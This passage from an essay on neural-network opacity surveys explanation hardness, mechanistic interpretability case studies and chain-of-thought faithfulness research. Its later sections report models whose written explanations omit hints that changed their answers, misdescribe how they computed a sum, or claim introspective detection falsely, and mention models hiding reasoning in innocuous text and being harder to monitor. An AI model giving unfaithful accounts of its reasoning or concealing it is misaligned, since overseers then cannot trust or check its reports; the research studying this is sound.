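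This hardness may also correspond only loosely to opacity. The formula for a museum with 500 corridors is long, but every part of it has the same simple meaning, so a reader can understand what it computes without being able to find the smallest number of guards. Parity has a one-line description, yet its only sufficient reason lists every input. Barceló and colleagues present their results as a comparison between a formal measure and common opinion, and do not claim to have found the definitive notion of interpretability.

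The measure has one advantage over limits of human memory and attention, in that it applies to any agent that calculates step by step, including an AI system. Laplace's demon could still work through every case for a finite model, so the opacity remains contingent in Boge and Grünke's sense.

### Ordinary models and worst cases

A theorem about the hardest cases, like Rice's theorem, doesn't establish how hard it is to explain a particular model. With random forests, for example, Izza and Marques-Silva expressed the search for a sufficient reason as a logical formula and used a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. For forests of realistic size, the solver usually took a fraction of a second to find an explanation with nothing superfluous. On average, it was more than ten times faster than a popular approximate method whose explanations aren't guaranteed to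 be correct.

Forests are hard to explain in theory, but a better method worked on real examples, and the same might happen with trained networks. Adolfi and colleagues accept that training could produce a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it, because current methods often give conflicting or unfaithful circuits. These failures are weak evidence that the task is hard, since a poor method can also fail at an easy task.

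*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) reports that some explanations can be prohibitively hard to compute even for models considered interpretable, such as decision trees and lists of rules, while others are easy under the right conditions. Most of this research concerns explanations of single outputs, although *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach to explanations of a model's overall logic.

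### Explanations that are easier to find

People rarely need the shortest possible explanation. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) describes a small random forest that recognises a type of orchid from four features. For a plant with all four, one sufficient reason for the classification is that it has fragrant flowers and is sympodial, meaning that new shoots grow from the base of old ones. Another is that it has one or two leaves, has large flowers and is sympodial. The second reason is longer, but it is equally correct and every feature in it is needed.

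Audemard and colleagues also propose *majoritary reasons*, which fix the output of more than half the trees individually and so guarantee the forest's output. A simple algorithm finds one by dropping inputs in turn and checking each tree separately. Majoritary reasons can in theory be much longer than necessary, but in the paper's experiments they were generally slightly shorter than the sufficient reasons that a slower algorithm found.

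Other relaxations help less. One is to look for inputs that fix the output with high probability instead of with certainty, but *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that the hardness of finding such explanations extends to forests and networks. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, it is often hard even to approximate explanations of what would have had to be different for the output to change.

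Artelt and colleagues also discuss what this means for policymakers who want to regulate explanations. If a law required lenders to state the smallest change that would have secured a loan, that change might be impossible to compute for a large network. Lenders could find a sufficient change, though not necessarily the smallest, with much less computation. They could list the differences between the applicant and somebody who received a loan, then discard them one at a time as long as the model still approves the loan. Each test takes a single run of the model. Shortening a sufficient reason in the same way is much harder for a network, because each step requires proof that no setting of the discarded inputs would change the output.

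Either kind of explanation is useful only if the person receiving it understands what the inputs mean. An applicant can act on an explanation that refers to debt or income. A list of 300 pixels that determine the label "panda" does not show what pattern the pixels form, which is also a limit of attribution.

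## What reverse engineering of trained networks has shown

A list of decisive inputs leaves out the steps between input and output. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to recover these steps from a trained network. One complete success would refute the claim that every trained network is essentially opaque, meaning that the nature of human beings prevents them from knowing how it works. A failure would prove much less, because a better method may succeed later.

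### Proposing a circuit and testing it

Researchers usually start by guessing which parts of a network matter for a task and what each part does. They then overwrite the value of a part while the network runs and compare the output with their prediction. In the first exclusive-or network, for example, they might guess that the second hidden unit cancels a double count. Holding this unit at 0 should then change the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 2 and leave the other three outputs unchanged, which it does. Someone who guessed that the unit detected the second switch would have wrongly predicted a change for (0, 1) as well.

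Researchers call the removal of a part *ablation*. They ablate everything outside a circuit to check that the circuit is sufficient, and they ablate the circuit itself to see whether performance collapses, which would show that it is necessary. The result can depend on the replacement value. For example, holding the same hidden unit at ¼, its average over the four inputs, changes all four outputs instead of one. A harder test is to use the guess to predict what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs, including when it will make mistakes.

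### Addition on a circle

The best-known complete case of reverse engineering is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained small *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when the sum is divided by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. A transformer has *attention* layers, which move information between positions in a text, and ordinary layers of hidden units, which process each position separately. The main network had one attention layer and one layer of 512 hidden units. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

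The network soon added every training pair correctly but did badly on pairs left out of training. Its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement that researchers call *grokking*. To add them correctly, the network must have been doing more than looking up memorised answers.

The procedure that Nanda and colleagues found resembles reading a clock. If the numbers from 0 to 112 stand around a circle, each number corresponds to an angle, and adding two angles automatically starts again from 0 after a full turn. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

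cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The two numbers are a and b, and w is 2πk/113, where the whole number k sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. On an ordinary clock, 1 and 2 have angles of 30 and 60 degrees. The first formula gives 0.87 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.87 = 0, and the second gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, or about 1. The point (0, 1) lies at 90 degrees, which is the position of 3.

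The network then gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The right answer scores 1 and the others score less, but with 113 positions on the circle, the closest wrong answers score 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. A number that is close to the right answer on one circle is usually far from it on another. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

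### How the researchers checked the account

Nanda and colleagues first looked for these waves in the weights and hidden units. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a formula built from the sines and cosines of a single circle. When they replaced those units' values with the ones the formulas gave, the loss rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy did not change.

They also removed parts of the computation and measured the loss. Removing any one of the five circles from the output scores made the loss significantly worse, while removing everything else reduced it by 70 per cent. In the hidden layer, ten directions carry the sines and cosines of the five circles. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, and removing only them raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 from assigning every answer the same probability. The circuit is therefore sufficient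 and necessary, and the parts of the network outside it seem to have made its predictions slightly worse.

Some details remain unexplained. The other 79 hidden units did not fit the simple formulas as well, and a weighted sum of the five scores leaves 5 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores unexplained. But anyone who knows the procedure can explain, without listing the weights, how the network adds two numbers.

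Knowing the procedure also helped the researchers understand training. They removed the five circles from partly trained versions of the network and measured the loss on the training pairs. Between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400, this loss rose while the intact network's performance hardly changed, so the network was coming to depend on the circles well before its accuracy on new pairs improved. Over the next few thousand passes, the network lost what it had memorised. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, which favours the circles because they need smaller weights. The 2024 survey *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* presents the case as evidence that these methods can reveal how networks learn as well as how they process information. This partly overcomes the training-opacity that Søgaard describes, although the phases do not explain why the network settled on those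 five circles.

### A different procedure for the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that not every network that adds by placing numbers on circles uses the clock procedure. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and compared a standard one with a version whose attention layer always gave the same weight to every position. Both reached perfect accuracy and placed the numbers on circles, but only the standard one used the clock procedure.

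The other network averaged the two points on the circle, which gives their midpoint. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 2 lies at 45 degrees, and so does the midpoint of 0 and 3. The midpoint of 7 and 8 lies at 225 degrees, directly across the centre. All three pairs add up to 3 modulo 12, and all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Every sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line closest to the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues call this the *pizza* procedure because the regions around the lines look like slices.

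The clock procedure has to multiply values that depend on the two inputs, which a standard attention layer can do. The pizza procedure needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ordinary hidden units because |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). Its weakness is that when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, like 1 and 7 or 2 and 8 on a clock face, their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle of 59, but some nearly are, and their midpoints give only a weak signal. Using several circles with different spacings reduces the problem. The pizza network was right 32.8 per cent of the time with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

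This weakness helped the researchers distinguish the two procedures. In a pizza network, the score of the right answer should depend on how far apart the two inputs are, and in the fixed-attention network it did. For single circles in that network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the output scores, and the clock formula about 75 per cent. A researcher who had considered only the clock might have taken 75 per cent as fairly good evidence that the network used it.

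The procedure a network learned depended on its width and the strength of its attention layer. Many networks used neither of the two procedures in a recognisable form. Only about 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of the non-circular networks to later work, so even for modular addition they did not explain how some successful networks work.

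### Looking for the right description

Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed harder to explain than those trained on modular addition. When researchers broke the multiplication networks' weights down into waves, as Nanda and colleagues had done for addition, they found a mixture of all frequencies instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analysis, which used waves suited to addition. With waves suited to multiplication, the pattern again reduces to a few frequencies, and the network turns out to convert multiplication into addition.

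The conversion works like a table of logarithms. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. To multiply 6 by 4, one can add their exponents, 3 and 4, to get 7. The powers repeat every six steps, so an exponent of 7 is equivalent to an exponent of 1, and the answer is 3¹, or 3. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 24 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.

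The network was the same in both analyses. It had seemed uninterpretable because researchers were using the wrong description, and they found a better one because mathematicians had already developed it. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model that generates an image of the answer from images of the two numbers. The procedure is therefore not limited to transformers that receive numbers as symbols.

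### Replacing part of a large model

Large language models have too many units for anyone to examine each one, and many units respond to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore studied a substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. This *replacement model* keeps the attention layers but replaces the ordinary hidden units with 30 million features. A separate training procedure, related to the one for sparse autoencoders, finds features that together reproduce the original layers' outputs as closely as possible. On average, only about 235 features are active for each word or word fragment.

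The researchers draw an *attribution graph* for a particular prompt, in which arrows show how strongly each active feature raises or lowers others. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program keeps roughly the most influential tenth of the features, and the researchers group those with related meanings by hand.

When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". It might have memorised the whole answer or first worked out that the state was Texas. The graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test the longer path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an intermediate step, because the change would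 not have produced "Sacramento" if the model had relied only on the direct path.

The method can also reveal steps that are hard to guess from the output. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it began the second line. Suppressing the features for "rabbit" led it to write a different line that ended in "habit". The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

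### What the replacement leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so this is not a success rate for language use in general. They add that even in the successful cases, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) measured some of the gaps in *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper on the method. They tested the replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model on prompts that the original got right without being very confident. The two models gave the same most likely next word half the time. To study one prompt, the researchers add an error term wherever the replacement differs from the original. These terms force the outputs to match exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models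 work in the same way. A better test is to disturb both models in the same place and compare the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew in later layers.

Nobody can interpret the error terms, and in some cases they hide nearly everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malicious software, using oddly spelled and capitalised words. The model refused, but almost all the active nodes for the odd words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

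The method also treats the model's attention patterns as given and does not explain them. In one example, the model correctly answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended by choosing option B, 1945. The graph showed that a feature marking the correct option led to the answer "B". It did not show how the model had identified that option as correct, which is what a user asking why the model chose 1945 would want to know.

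Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that a safety audit using their present method would very likely miss some important computation, and that the model's mechanisms can apparently "only be faithfully described using an overwhelmingly large causal graph". They regard the graphs as a source of hypotheses, which researchers then have to test on the original model. Those tests give good support for the steps they checked, such as the one through Texas, but can't rule out steps that never appeared in a graph.

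### Networks with few connections

Researchers can also train a model to be easier to read from the start, instead of building a readable substitute for a finished one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero, so each unit had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

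They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations of a piece of code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that performed well with everything else fixed at its average value. For the same task performance, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, *dense* model that predicted code equally well. Ablating the sparse circuits badly damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

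The circuit for closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit is active at any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention component uses the first unit to find the opening mark, then copies the value of the second to the place where the text should close. The two units and the attention component have 41 connections in all, few enough for a reader to check what else they might be doing.

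Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Two opening brackets among ten symbols give the same average as one among five, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as flat. It did, even when they tested the whole model instead of the isolated circuit, and dense models of similar ability made the same error. Describing the circuit as counting brackets would be roughly right but would miss this error, so an explanation's usefulness can depend on details that a summary leaves out.

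Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both for training and for use, and they do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. Making a model sparser generally makes it less capable. Larger models ease this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

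They also made a preliminary attempt to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with *bridges* that translate between their internal states. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A test on a different task had a weaker effect.

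Later work examined single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. People can thus sometimes find meanings in a network after training, and how much they can find seems to depend partly on how engineers train it.

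### Many circuits for one network

Several different circuits in the same network may pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that gave the right answers without the rest of the network. They also found an average of 535.8 consistent ways per circuit to read its units as logical operations such as "and" and "or", or more than 45,000 in total.

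They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate procedures for computing exclusive-or and searching the network for places that might carry out each one. A place counted only if changing its values always had the effect on the output that the procedure predicted. They found 159 such places, with some for each procedure, so intervening on the network was not enough to single out one account of how it worked.

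The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

Some of this variety may be harmless. Suppose a network contains two copies of an exclusive-or circuit and outputs 1 if either copy does. Each copy is sufficient on its own, so both pass the test, but the correct account is that one copy is redundant. But redundancy does not explain how two different procedures can both pass the intervention tests. Méloux and colleagues call accounts incompatible if they give different procedures for the same behaviour or put the same procedure in different places.

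They consider several replies. If people want an explanation only to predict or control a network, any account that lets them do so may be good enough. Those who want a unique account could require, for example, that it cover every internal state or show that the parts it omits make no difference. Preferring the simplest account probably won't single one out, because several may be equally simple or nearly so. Physicists also use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

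Whether non-uniqueness supports essential opacity depends on what the rival accounts disagree about. If they predict different results for some intervention, researchers can carry it out and reject at least one of them, as they could with the clock and the pizza. If they agree about every possible intervention, it is hard to say what fact about the network remains unknown, since in a network this small anyone can work out every value for every input. The finding is a serious objection to claims to have found *the* circuit after a few tests, but it does not show that humans cannot know how the network works.

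Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. This is reasonable, especially since researchers can run far fewer of the possible checks on large models.

### Which essential claims survive

The modular-addition network is a counterexample to the claim that trained networks as such are essentially opaque. Gradient descent set its parameters and nobody gave them meanings in advance, but people can now explain how it adds. Humphreys's complaint that connectionist models lack an explicit algorithm linking inputs to outputs is false of this network, even at the level at which people describe the numbers. Zerilli's suggestion that the interactions among inputs are practically impossible to disentangle is also false if taken as a claim about all networks. In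 modular addition, each number's effect on the answer depends on the other number, and two lines of trigonometry describe how they interact.

The results on Claude 3.5 Haiku weaken the claim that large language models are essentially opaque, because researchers identified some intermediate steps and changed them with predictable effects. They do not refute the claim, because under Humphreys's definition a system is opaque unless every relevant element is known, and the researchers say they found only a small fraction. Wolfram expects that there will be no general account of what training has found, only simpler descriptions of limited parts. That expectation fits these results well, but it fails for the modular-addition network.

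These results do not affect the hardness theorems, which concern only the worst cases. They also do not show that people could recognise a procedure for which they had no concept. Researchers used existing mathematics to understand the networks for addition and multiplication, and they could label Haiku's features only where they recognised what the features had in common.

The choice of tasks and prompts also limits what the successes can show about more capable models. Researchers chose arithmetic and quotation marks because these tasks already had short descriptions, and Lindsey and colleagues mostly reported prompts for which their method had worked. Gao and colleagues say that more capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. The circuits found so far don't rule this out, because none of them performs such a task.

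## Language models that explain themselves in words

A user can ask a language model why it gave an answer, and the model will write something that reads like an explanation, which a decision tree or an image classifier cannot do. But the same network produces both the answer and the explanation, and ordinary training does not guarantee that the explanation describes how the network reached the answer.

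### Reasoning on the page

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The network calculates a probability for each token that could come next. A program then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Developers train *reasoning models* to write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer.

The written steps can be part of the calculation. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before it produces a token. To perform a longer sequence, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. For example, a model working out 17 × 24 + 9 may write that 17 × 24 is 408, and then only has to add 9.

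Readers can sometimes learn from a model's chain of thought without inspecting the network. A commenter on Crooked Timber tested a model that screens text for explicit sex by giving it examples in which the characters were only attracted to each other. The model let the examples through, and the reason given in its chain of thought was that the instructions covered only explicit content. Anyone who wanted it to reject romance as well could see how to change the instructions.

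The text does not record the computation inside the network between one token and the next, and some designs allow more of it, such as *looped* transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts fear that companies will extend this technique until people can no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

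### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that works out its last digit. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

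The school method of addition is correct, so a user would have no reason to doubt the explanation, but it doesn't describe what the network did. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, whereas its circuits for adding only had to produce correct sums.

In this case the explanation came after the answer, but steps that appear before an answer can also mislead. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, describes a math problem in which Claude first settled on the number the calculation should reach, then found steps leading to it. Anyone reading the steps would think the number followed from them.

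### Planted hints

People usually don't know what caused a model's answer, so they cannot check whether the model's explanation is complete. Researchers can get around this by adding an influence themselves. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and measured how often the chain of thought mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. The rate was 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation may still be incomplete. When training led models to exploit hints more often, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

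Young ran a similar experiment on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested answer, and calculated:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

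One hint only moved the suggested answer to the top of the list. It changed few answers, and Young excluded it from the comparison of hint types. The other five were statements or labels added to the question:

| What the hint claims | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
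| Data tags on the question give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

These hints changed the answer in about a third of the runs, and the chain of thought acknowledged them in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The models were less likely to mention social pressure, such as an expert's opinion, than information that amounted to cheating.

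Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and size explained little of the difference. Two 32-billion-parameter models scored 56.3 and 81.0 per cent. Size is therefore a poor predictor of how completely a model describes its own reasoning, even if Søgaard is right that size makes networks hard to understand.

### What the rates measure

The rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Chen and colleagues' experiment and 74.8 per cent in Young's. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found 59 per cent with a similar method. Young suggests that his figure is higher than Chen's because his hints were more explicit and his definition of acknowledgement was broader, and perhaps because the model had changed.

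Two ways of judging the same responses can also give different results. Young's main judge, another language model, classified 53.9 per cent of the relevant chains of thought as acknowledging the professor's opinion. A second procedure, which began by searching for phrases such as "professor believes", classified 97.3 per cent that way. The search counted any mention of the professor, even if the chain of thought then gave other reasons for agreeing, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning *depended* on the professor's opinion.

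Young's rule for identifying influence is also imperfect, because adding a sentence to a question can change a model's answer for unrelated reasons. The hint about an earlier conversation changed 650 of 5,976 answers. If 3 per cent of the 5,976, or about 179, would have switched to the suggested answer anyway, their chains of thought had no influence to acknowledge, and the acknowledgement rate for the remaining 471 would be about 49 per cent instead of 35.5. The true number of such switches is unknown, but they distort the rate most for hints that changed few answers.

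Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable. Chua and Evans gave the same test to a DeepSeek model without reasoning training, and it scored only 7 per cent. They also found evidence that reward models, which score responses during training, make explanations less faithful.

Users who see only the final answer learn even less. Using a simple keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young takes this to mean that models systematically suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that the instructions asked for one of four options, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning.

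A chain of thought that omits a hint may still contain steps that affected the answer. Young notes that Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes and checking whether the answer changed. The effect varied considerably between tasks. Baker and colleagues argue that even an incomplete chain of thought can help people detect unsafe behaviour, as long as it is correlated with that behaviour. Written reasoning still gives monitors some information about the newest models, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

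### What a model can report about its internal states

The hint experiments compare a model's text with a cause outside the network. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside the network for the information that a model can put into words. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, rests on this average:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

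Here h is the list of numbers representing the network's state at one layer and one position in the text, and h_final is the state at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Each entry in J is the rate at which one number in h_final would change if one number in h increased slightly. The researchers averaged these rates over 1,000 prompts for each layer.

Multiplying a state by J, and then by the weights that normally turn the last layer into token scores, produces a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model write, immediately or later. Because J is an average over many contexts, the list can include words that the model is not about to write but could use if asked.

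Each word corresponds to a direction in the space of possible states. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* component of a state as the part that a small number of these directions can reproduce. This component accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the network's states.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered. When they swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". They then divided the network's representations of various concepts into a J-space component, typically 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space components put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the much larger remainders.

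The lens selects directions by their effect on words, so their influence on what the model writes is unsurprising. The more informative result is how little the rest of the representation influences the report.

Gurnee and colleagues also adapted an earlier test of introspection. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its network, and they wrote the start of its reply, which claimed to have detected one. In most trials, the model then named the concept whose direction they had added while it read the prompt, such as "lightning". Such reports therefore depend partly on the network's internal state. But when the researchers added nothing, the most likely reply was "elephant". This reply may also reflect an internal state, because the word was already prominent in the lens, but the claim that someone had implanted it was false.

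### Calculations that the model cannot describe

Networks can also use information without the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model then said that the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The swap changed the language used by the part of the network that produced the report, but not by the part that continued the text.

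A second experiment used text with lines of a fixed width. The model broke new lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Replacing values in the forties with values in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke its lines.

Something similar might explain the model's account of how it added 36 and 59. If the two parallel paths operate outside the J-space, the model cannot report them and has to rely on what it has learned about how people add. Gurnee and colleagues did not test this, but they found that swapping the directions for number words often failed to change the model's answers. Either the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens misses the directions the model uses for them.

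Some arithmetic does appear in the lens. While Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in successive layers, in that order. A model might therefore be able to report its intermediate results but not explain how it added 4 and 17.

Written reasoning can partly substitute for the J-space. When researchers suppressed the most active J-space directions, Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on mathematical problems that it had to answer directly. Its performance fell much less when it could write out the steps, presumably because the text held the intermediate results.

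The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it doesn't show how they are related, so readers of a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" have to guess how the network connects the three. The researchers can't make sense of some lists at all. They also warn that a harmful behaviour might become automatic enough to bypass the J-space, in which case it might not appear in either the lens's output or the model's own reports.

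### The doctor and the eyebrows

People also give explanations that leave out what influenced them. In Søgaard's example, Mary, the doctor whose patients with sleep apnoea all had bushy eyebrows, diagnoses Eric with the condition. Eric, who noticed her looking at his eyebrows, complains to the National Board of Health. The board cannot settle the matter by asking Mary, because she may be unaware of the bias, and psychologists have found that people's reports about their own minds can be unreliable.

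Søgaard argues that networks have an advantage here because every calculation behind an output is explicit and we could in principle print it out, which we can't do for Mary's brain. He adds that a complete record of billions of neurons would not be a useful explanation. The same applies to a printout from a large network. Lindsey and colleagues had access to every number Haiku produced when it added 36 and 59, but still needed attribution graphs to find the two paths.

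Full access is more useful for experiments. Researchers can ask a model the same question twice with one sentence changed, and the model will not remember the first attempt unless they supply it. The board cannot repeat Eric's visit to Mary with different eyebrows and no memory of the first visit. It could study how she treats many patients, but this would not show what decided Eric's diagnosis. Experiments on a model still require someone to suspect the right influence, as Eric did.

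The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Crooked Timber, thinks that much of the opacity of relying on language models resembles that of relying on human experts. Another commenter objects that people have far less background familiarity with AI than with other people, which makes a model's explanations harder to judge. Patients know that doctors can be tired, hurried or prejudiced, so they have some idea of what a doctor's explanation might omit. But few people would suspect that a model might add 36 and 59 by one method and describe another.

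### Whether a false explanation adds opacity

An explanation that a model gives after its answer cannot make the calculation behind that answer more opaque. Haiku had already added 36 and 59 when the researchers asked how it had done so, and a different reply would not have changed the two paths it used. The false explanation is misleading evidence about a calculation that was already opaque.

An inaccurate explanation can still leave users worse off than no explanation. A user who believes that the model carried the 1 knows no more about the actual calculation than a user with no explanation, and has less reason to investigate because they don't know that anything is missing.

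A chain of thought that comes before the answer is different, because later tokens can depend on it. When they do, it is one of the relevant elements in Humphreys's sense, and being able to read it reduces opacity. But the chain of thought could itself be opaque. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can hide reasoning in text that seems to be about something else. Like a hidden unit, such a code would be opaque because nobody had assigned its function, but it would be harder to notice in ordinary sentences.

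Programs written by hand can also give false explanations. A programmer could write a lending program that rejects applicants because of their postcode but prints "insufficient income". Anyone with the code could see that the message does not match the rule. With a language model, researchers have to discover the rule before they can check the explanation against it.
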